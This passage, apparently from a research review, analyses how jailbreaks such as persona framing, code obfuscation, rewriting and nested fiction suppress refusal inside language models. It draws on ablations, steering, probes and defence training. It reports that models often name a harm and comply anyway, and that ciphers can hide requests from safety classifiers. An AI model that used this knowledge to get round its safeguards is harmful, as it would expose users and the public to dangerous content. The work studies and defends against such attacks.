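One way to share out the credit is to average each part's effect over all six possible orders of adding the parts. The persona goes in first in two orders, last in two, and second in the other two. Its average effect on harmful answers is therefore (2 × 3.8 + 31.2 + 24.5 + 2 × 14.4)/6, or about 15.3 points. The same calculation for the other parts gives:

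| Part | Rise in harmful answers (points) | Fall in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Scenario | 23.6 | 31.7 |
| Closing instructions | 27.4 | 23.1 |

The scenario removes the most refusals. The closing instructions do the most to make answers harmful, probably because they specify what the answer should contain. Without them, models that had stopped refusing gave vague or harmless replies more often. The persona contributes least to both results, but it still accounts for about a quarter of the total effect.

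The persona's effect is also the least certain. The judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as doubtful. If every doubtful or "other" label were wrong in the direction that changed the result most, the persona's effect, measured at 12.4 points, could be as low as −26.5 or as high as +46.3, while the two larger effects would remain positive. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, but no human has independently checked these labels.

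### Undoing one part at a time

Chowdhury and colleagues also kept the full prompt but steered the activations at the start of the answer towards the average activations for prompts missing one part. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful answers, averaged over two of the prompts and two layers per model.

| Part undone | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
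| Scenario, no persona in prompt | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Closing instructions, no persona in prompt | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario, persona in prompt | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Closing instructions, persona in prompt | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Undoing the persona had little effect except in Gemma. But undoing either of the other parts usually had much less effect when the prompt contained a persona. The persona may act as a backup that keeps the model compliant when another part stops working. This role would not be visible in the persona's own row of the table.

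This steering is a poor defence. Undoing the scenario without a persona raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. It seems to have made these models more likely to refuse in general, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A narrower change in Llama had a smaller side effect. Using one of the four prompts, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads in one layer with the output those heads produce when the scenario is missing. Attention heads are units that carry information from earlier tokens. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.4% to 0.8%. For the closing instructions, the largest effect, 33.3 points, came from a different kind of unit in an earlier layer, so the scenario and the closing instructions appear to work through different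 places in the model.

The researchers suspected that the three heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two kinds of instruction changed the answers a great deal. But some swaps between different wordings of the analysis instruction did too, so the researchers could not confirm what the heads represent.

### Can a situation change the character?

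Harmful answers reached 65.8% without any persona in the prompt, so a prompt can remove refusals without naming a character. This result is still compatible with persona shift, because a model might infer from a scenario what sort of person is speaking.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al.) reports that requests for a particular authorial voice moved models away from the Assistant in simulated conversations, even though the users had not assigned a role. This gives some reason to think the same could happen in this scenario. The closing instructions are less likely to cause such a shift because they set out a defined task, and bounded tasks, technical questions and practical how-to requests kept models close to the Assistant in the same conversations.

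An instruction about the form of an answer can also suppress refusal, even when it doesn't obviously suggest a new character. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions from a test of hazardous knowledge, with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, the model almost never refused, even on questions it usually refused without them. The similarity between its activations and the refusal direction also fell to about a third, almost as low as for harmless prompts.

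Epifantsev and colleagues then separated the sentence about the model's role from the instruction to answer with a letter. The instruction, not the role sentence, suppressed the sign of refusal, wherever they placed it in the prompt. Switching off the attention heads that favour answer letters raised the probability of a refusal's first word from under 1% to about 5%, so competition between choosing a letter and refusing explains at least part of the effect. The results for Qwen3 8B were much weaker. The closing instructions in a role-play prompt could work similarly, by committing the model to a kind of answer that leaves no natural place for a refusal.

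Calling the result a persona shift doesn't explain why the model answered if any instruction that makes a model answer counts as a new persona. The term could still describe the model becoming more compliant, and Zhong and Li produced something like this by steering.

A model playing a malicious character should produce harmful answers even to harmless requests. When Llama was given the scenario and closing instructions of one prompt but no persona, the judge labelled 31.4% of its answers to harmless requests as harmful. Across two of the prompts, this rate was lower with the persona than without it in all four models, and in Qwen3 it fell from 41.5% to 19.6%. A malicious character is not the only possible explanation for the harmful answers. The scenarios present the request as part of some hostile activity, so a model might add harmful content to fit the situation. Some labels may also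 be wrong, since answers about attacks can look much like answers about defending against them.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

The persona's modest effect may also reflect the choice of personas. *The Assistant Axis* places roles such as analyst and consultant near the Assistant end, so a respectable profession might not move a model far. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, used 80 fictional characters from four moral levels, ranging from paragons such as Superman to villains such as Voldemort. They matched each character with five harmful tasks that suited it. The table shows how often five of their eight models complied when the prompt added only the character, without a scene:

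| Model | No character | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 57.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.1% | 14.1% | 21.0% | 69.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 18.9% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 35.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The rates without a character are high because the tasks already contained persuasive arguments. Even so, playing a hero made every model in the table safer, and playing a villain made harmful answers far more common in three of them. If role play weakened refusal only by making the prompt unfamiliar or adding instructions, playing Superman should have weakened it too.

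Differences between the tasks don't explain the result. In a separate test on Qwen3 32B, Qin and colleagues swapped the villains' and the paragons' tasks. The villains complied 59% of the time with either set, while the paragons complied 27% of the time with their own tasks and 18% with the villains'.

The largest increase in compliance came between flawed heroes and egoists, so a character can be unsafe without being malicious. It may only need to be willing to break rules for its own benefit. Llama complied less often as a villain than as an egoist or with no character at all, perhaps because its safety training included obvious villains, as Claude v1.3's apparently did. GPT-OSS rarely complied, whichever character it played.

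Qin and colleagues also rewrote the tasks as immersive scenes. For villains, this lowered compliance by 4 points in Qwen3 32B and raised it by 9 in DeepSeek, much smaller changes than the 32 and 29 points that the character had added. The scene had a larger effect in Llama, raising compliance from 35.9% to 57.4%. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, the scenario contributed more than the persona, so which part has the stronger effect depends on the character and the model.

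### Recognising the risk and complying anyway

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Qin and colleagues had a language model check this reasoning for two things: whether it identified the request as harmful, illegal or against policy, and whether it argued that the model had to comply to stay true to its character. They borrowed the second category from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who studied how people justify harmful acts to themselves, and they don't claim that models have the mental states Bandura described. These are the results for villains in immersive scenes:

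| Model | Complied | Recognised the risk | Argued from the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 86.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.8% | 63.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.5% | 54.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.0% | 92.9% | 17.2% |

Qwen3 32B complied in 86% of cases and recognised the risk in 66%, so it must have done both in at least 52%. Qin and colleagues report that in 92% of successful villain jailbreaks, the model recognised the harm and then justified complying. That is hard to reconcile with their table. Even if Qwen3 32B complied in every case where it recognised the risk, those cases would make up only 77% (66/86) of its successful jailbreaks. Under role play, models often recognise the harm and comply anyway, but in a sizeable minority of cases they don't mention the risk in their written reasoning.

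This reasoning may not cause the answer. A judge shown only the reasoning predicted with 93.5% accuracy whether the model would comply, so the reasoning is at least closely related to the outcome. But some other factor could determine that the model will comply before it writes a justification that fits.

The justifications also read more like an actor's than a villain's, since a villain would have no reason to argue that it must stay in character. This fits Danilov and colleagues' account, in which the Assistant is immersed in a part. It also fits the competing-objectives explanation, in which the instruction to play the role outweighs the training to refuse.

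A model can learn to refuse while staying in character. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 180 examples in which a character notices the danger, rejects the argument from consistency and refuses in its own manner, along with some ordinary role play. On held-out cases, harmful compliance fell from 25.8% to 8.6%, and the model's score for staying in character rose from 0.95 to 0.98. With characters it had not seen in training, harmful compliance fell from 7.8% to 4.4%.

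## Do role play and obfuscation work in the same way inside a model?

Role play and obfuscation probably work differently inside a model, although both end with the model failing to refuse. In the models Chowdhury and colleagues tested, role play left most of the harm signal over the request intact. Obfuscation might instead keep the model from detecting the harm at all. *HARC* compared three kinds of jailbreak on the same two measurements and found three different patterns in Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers have found signs of a common mechanism, so the answer depends partly on which stage of the process researchers examine.

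### Two signals, three attacks

The *HARC* researchers built their harmfulness and refusal directions much as Zhao and colleagues had, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The strength of a signal is the cosine between the activation $x$ and the direction $v$:

$$p = \frac{x\cdot v}{\|x\|\,\|v\|}$$

If the direction is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has length 5 and scores 3/5 = 0.6, while (−3, 4) scores −0.6. A negative harm score means the activation points away from harm.

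One attack gave the model a rule-breaking persona. In another, a second language model kept rewriting the request until the target answered. The last hid the request in computer code. The researchers measured only prompts that had succeeded, and they focused on a late layer, where the two directions are easiest to tell apart. Around the middle of the network, the directions nearly merge. This was the pattern in Llama:

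| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present |
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting | Negative | Present |
| Code obfuscation | About as in harmless requests | About as in harmless requests |

The persona framing row agrees with Chowdhury and colleagues' findings, and with the villains in Qin and colleagues' experiment that named the risk and complied anyway. The code obfuscation row fits mismatched generalisation, because the model could work with the code but didn't treat its content as dangerous.

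The harm signal is the more informative of the two columns. A weak refusal signal just before the answer may only reflect that the model is about to comply, but the harm signal comes from the end of the request, where it differs across the three attacks.

Rewriting is an exception to the paper's own summary, according to which successful attacks suppress refusal before the first word. The refusal signal was present, yet the model answered. Perhaps the signal was too weak to stop the model from answering, or the attack worked through one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that the harm signal was negative because the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded text. Rewriting is also hard to classify as either framing or obfuscation, since it disguises the request but anyone can read it.

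The clean three-way split appeared only in Llama. In Qwen2.5 7B, persona framing and rewriting both produced moderate to high readings on both signals, with persona framing closer to plain harmful requests. Only the code attack looked the same in both models, overlapping with harmless prompts in each. Each family was tested with only one attack, so the results could reflect peculiarities of those three attacks.

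### Harm signals return during the answer

The researchers also looked for the two signals while the model was writing, using new directions computed from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of an answer. The new harmfulness direction is the average for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. The new refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. Since Llama normally refused the harmful requests, they obtained harmful answers by removing its refusal direction.

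During the answer, the harm signal was strong for both persona framing and rewriting, although rewriting had hidden the harm before the answer began. The signal was only moderate for the code attack. The attacks grouped the same way in Qwen.

A model processes its own answer as it writes, so a strong harm signal may only reflect that the text has become openly harmful. That would also explain the weaker signal for the code attack, whose answers may still be partly in code. A defence can use the signal whatever its cause. This may help explain why the training in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, which taught models to break off partway through a harmful answer, blocked the secret-language prompt almost completely.

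The refusal signal during the answer is harder to interpret. It was also strong for persona framing and rewriting, and the researchers conclude that it came too late to change what the model did. But they measured it along a direction built by subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so a harmful answer ought to score low. Part of the explanation may be that they plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signals peaked, which would pick up even a brief rise in the refusal signal.

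### Training the two signals to rise together

If persona framing works by separating harm from refusal, tying the two together should help. The *HARC* method fine-tunes a model with a penalty for each harmful prompt:

$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

The target $m$ is 0.5. If the harm signal is 0.6 and the refusal signal is 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training can reduce it only by raising the refusal signal. The penalty disappears once both signals reach 0.5. For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive reading on either signal. It applies the same rules during the answer. It also adds two terms that teach explicit refusals and keep harmless answers close to what they were.

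The researchers compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Attack | Llama, before | Llama, refusal training | Llama, coupling | Qwen, before | Qwen, refusal training | Qwen, coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Persuasion | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
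| Nested fiction | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Code obfuscation | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
| Average | 43.0 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 25.7 | 13.3 |

Most of the improvement came from refusal training, which doesn't depend on a theory about directions. But coupling slightly reduced the success of the code attack, whereas refusal training increased it. Coupling also led to fewer refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama refused 3.5% of these questions after coupling and 23.9% after refusal training.

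This test does not include the persona attack from the first comparison. After coupling, the activations for that attack moved towards those for plain harmful requests, which is encouraging, but the paper gives no success rate for it. The closest substitute is nested fiction, in which the model tells a story inside a story.

Code obfuscation was the hardest attack to stop. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, coupling reduced the attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, while the rates for the other three attacks fell below 1%. The researchers argue that the coupling penalty has almost no effect on a prompt that produces neither signal. But by the formula above, such a prompt incurs a penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, more than twice that of the earlier example. A more likely reason is that training used ordinary harmful requests, so the model learned to refuse when it recognized harm but still didn't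 recognize it in requests written in code.

Activation capping worked against several attacks, but this does not show that they share a cause, since aspirin also relieves headaches with very different causes. Its weaker effect on the code attack is more informative. If all four attacks worked in the same way, capping should have reduced the code attack's success about as much as that of the others.

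### Evidence for a common mechanism

The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky's *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024). They computed a vector for each class of jailbreak by averaging the change that the jailbreak made to a model's activations. They then subtracted the vector for one class while the model responded to jailbreaks of other classes. Only 0% to 14% of the previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector.

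The random vector alone stopped quite a few attacks, so some jailbreaks are evidently fragile. The difference is still large, and shows that a vector from one class can counter classes whose prompts mean something different. However, a jailbreak vector points from requests a model refuses towards requests it answers, so subtracting it may restore refusal regardless of how an attack removed it. Ball and colleagues also left out Base64 and ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so their result doesn't cover real ciphers.

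Ball and colleagues propose that jailbreaks share a mechanism, a weaker sense of harm, because effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the models' harmfulness signal. This conflicts with *HARC*, where persona framing left that signal in place. The two papers may be measuring different things, since Ball and colleagues first published before Zhao and colleagues had separated harmfulness from refusal, and their signal may combine the two.

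Another argument for shared causes starts from the fact that a jailbreak written for one model often works on another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests in 20 open models, with ten answers to each prompt. They also measured how similarly any two models represent 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt they found the 100 prompts with the closest activations in each model, and compared these lists of neighbours:

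$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Here $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models. Suppose a prompt about baking bread has prompts 1, 2 and 3 as its neighbours in one model and 2, 3 and 4 in the other. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the similarity for that prompt is 0.5.

No pair of highly similar models had weak jailbreak transfer. To test whether similarity caused the transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. The two models then represented prompts more similarly, and jailbreaks written for the imitator worked better on the original, even though the imitator was never trained on the original's answers to harmful requests. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit something more basic than gaps in safety training.

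This is good evidence that the same attack can exploit the same weakness in two models, but it doesn't show that two different attacks exploit the same weakness in one model. A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, points to a difference between families of attack, because persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. It suggests that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. Another possible explanation is that the second model can't decode the cipher, as happened when Wei and colleagues gave Base64 to GPT-3.5.

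### Evidence for several mechanisms

If all jailbreaks worked the same way, a classifier that predicts whether some of them will succeed should also work on the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 35 attack methods applied to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether an attack would succeed. The probes used only the activation at the last token of the prompt.

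When the test included only attack methods from the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in three of the five models and at least 70% of the time in the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left one of the ten most successful methods at a time out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy typically fell below 70%, and often below the 50% expected from guessing. The probes transferred fairly well only in a Mistral model, which the researchers describe as not safety-tuned. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

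The probes may have failed on new attacks simply because they had learned to identify each familiar attack and predict from how often it works. Success rates varied widely. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 4% and the best method reached 40%, while in the Mistral model one method succeeded more than 90% of the time. If one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, a probe that always predicts success for the first and failure for the second is right 90% of the time. But it has learned nothing about why either attack works, so it has no basis for predicting whether a new one will succeed.

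The researchers showed that the probes had found features that affect behaviour. When they changed the models' activations until a probe predicted jailbreak success or failure, harmful answers became more or less common accordingly. Pushing towards success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Nonlinear probes worked better for this than linear ones, so a single direction may miss part of what makes jailbreaks succeed. But the test used 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. If features learned from jailbreaks also control responses to plain requests, some of them probably affect refusal in general.

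He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, followed seven jailbreaks through the layers of five models. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then used them on the jailbreaks to see whether each still counted as harmful. In Llama 2 7B, three attacks looked harmless in every layer: one that recast the request as code, one that rewrote it and placed it inside a routine task, and nested fiction. Two others looked harmless in the early layers but harmful by the end. One of these was the rewriting attack from *HARC*, and the other was a method that evolves prompts by trial and error. (The early readings mean little, since the probes became reliable only around the tenth layer.)

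These groups do not match the division between framing and obfuscation. Nested fiction leaves the request in ordinary language, yet it looked as harmless as code. The result for rewriting also seems to contradict *HARC*, where rewriting had a negative harm signal.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the probes were measuring refusal. He and colleagues took their readings at the last token of the prompt, close to where Zhao and colleagues found activations grouped by refusal. Two of the three probe directions translated into "Sure" at one end and "Sorry" or "cannot" at the other. In *HARC*, rewriting left the refusal signal in place and code removed it, and these probes detected the same pattern. If so, nested fiction may have suppressed refusal without hiding any harm. However, the two papers studied different versions of Llama, so their results may also differ for other reasons.

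He and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that most strongly push a model towards words of refusal or agreement. In Llama 2 7B, one head stood out for each. The table gives their activity, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's normal level for plain harmful requests and the agreement head's for harmless ones:

| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
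| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Variations on human-written jailbreaks | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Rewriting inside a routine task | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Code | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Evolved prompts | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Rewriting by another model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Computed string of near-gibberish | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The table shows that jailbreaks differ in how they affect refusal and agreement, although He and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper, *JailbreakLens* (2024), that every jailbreak suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement. The last two attacks strengthened agreement but left the refusal head fully active. Evolved prompts weakened refusal somewhat and hardly affected agreement, while nested fiction changed both almost completely.

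The pattern also varies between models. Nested fiction lowered the refusal head's score to 0.11 in Llama 3 8B, but only to 0.76 in Vicuna 7B, a model fine-tuned from Llama. The code attack didn't lower it at all in Vicuna. So it isn't safe to assume that each kind of attack works through the same internal mechanism in every model. These scores measure only how strongly a head favours certain words. He and colleagues also warn that a model may not rely on the separation their probes detect.

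### A shared last step

The two sets of results are compatible if jailbreaks share a last step but reach it in different ways. Suppose that the strength of refusal depends on how strongly the model registers harm, $H$, and how closely it connects harm with refusal, $c$:

$$R = c \times H$$

For a plain harmful request, let $H$ and $c$ both be 1, so $R$ is 1. A persona might lower only $c$ to 0.1, and a disguise might lower only $H$ to 0.1, so $R$ is 0.1 in either case. Adding 0.9 directly to $R$ stops both attacks, and Ball and colleagues' subtraction may have done roughly this. Restoring the connection $c$ to 1 stops only the persona attack. This resembles the *HARC* results, where coupling nearly eliminated the persuasion and nested fiction attacks but left much of the code attack.

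This toy model doesn't fit the rewriting attack. In the toy model, a negative harm signal should produce a negative refusal signal, but the refusal signal was present. Something other than weak refusal, such as a stronger push towards agreement, may have decided the outcome.

Refusal is also not always weak at the start. Some jailbroken answers in *JailbreakLens* opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content. In one such case, which used an evolved prompt, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few words and then faded. This resembles the role-play answers in Bosco and Srinivasan's experiment that began with a disclaimer and then complied.

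In successful jailbreaks, refusal doesn't control the finished answer. This shared feature is close to the definition of a jailbreak, so it explains little about the cause. To establish a deeper common mechanism, researchers would have to show that different attacks act on the same thing at an earlier stage. The harm signals in Llama suggest that persona framing and code obfuscation act on different things at that stage.

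### Many attacks combine both

Attackers have no reason to use only one family of techniques. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, expert testing organisations and academic papers. They count 19 that use ciphers, and according to their labels, 5 of those also manipulate the model's persona. Two jailbreaks without ciphers manipulate the persona too, and all seven combine this with at least one other technique.

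This set was hand-picked, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all attacks use ciphers. Many of the attacks targeted safeguards against biological weapons, and on Anthropic's strongest models those safeguards include separate classifiers that screen the conversation. A cipher can hide text from a classifier as well as from the model's own safety training, so experts may use ciphers as much to evade classifiers as to keep the model from refusing.

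Attacks that combine role play with obfuscation make the two mechanisms hard to compare. If a prompt assigns a persona and enciphers the request, the harm and refusal signals may both be low, and researchers couldn't tell how much the persona contributed. They would have to remove one part at a time, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with role play. The prompts Yuan and colleagues used with real ciphers in 2023 were already combinations of this kind, since they also included a role statement and unsafe demonstrations.

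### Where the secret-language prompt would fall

The secret-language prompt should resemble persona framing, with the harm signal present and the refusal signal weak, because its request is in plain language, as in the persona attack in *HARC* and Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play prompts. If the model silently enciphered the question, as Yuan and colleagues originally hypothesized, the prompt should look more like the code attack.

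This is only a prediction. *HARC* measured the signals of three attacks, and He and colleagues followed seven through the layers, but neither set includes the secret-language prompt.

The role statement and the demonstrations come before the question, so unlike instructions placed after it, they can affect the model's activations over the question. Three unsafe answers might raise the harm signal even for a question about gardening. Researchers would therefore have to compare harmful and harmless questions under the same prompt, rather than compare requests with and without the prompt. They would also need a model that the prompt still works on and that outsiders can examine, such as the open models with only basic safety training in the later re-runs.

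The version of the prompt that names English would again be a useful control. If the harm signal stayed the same under both versions but the refusal signal fell only when the prompt named a code, the role statement would be acting on refusal without hiding the harm, as the persona attack did in Llama. If the harm signal also fell when the prompt named a code, mentioning a code would have some of the effect of using one.
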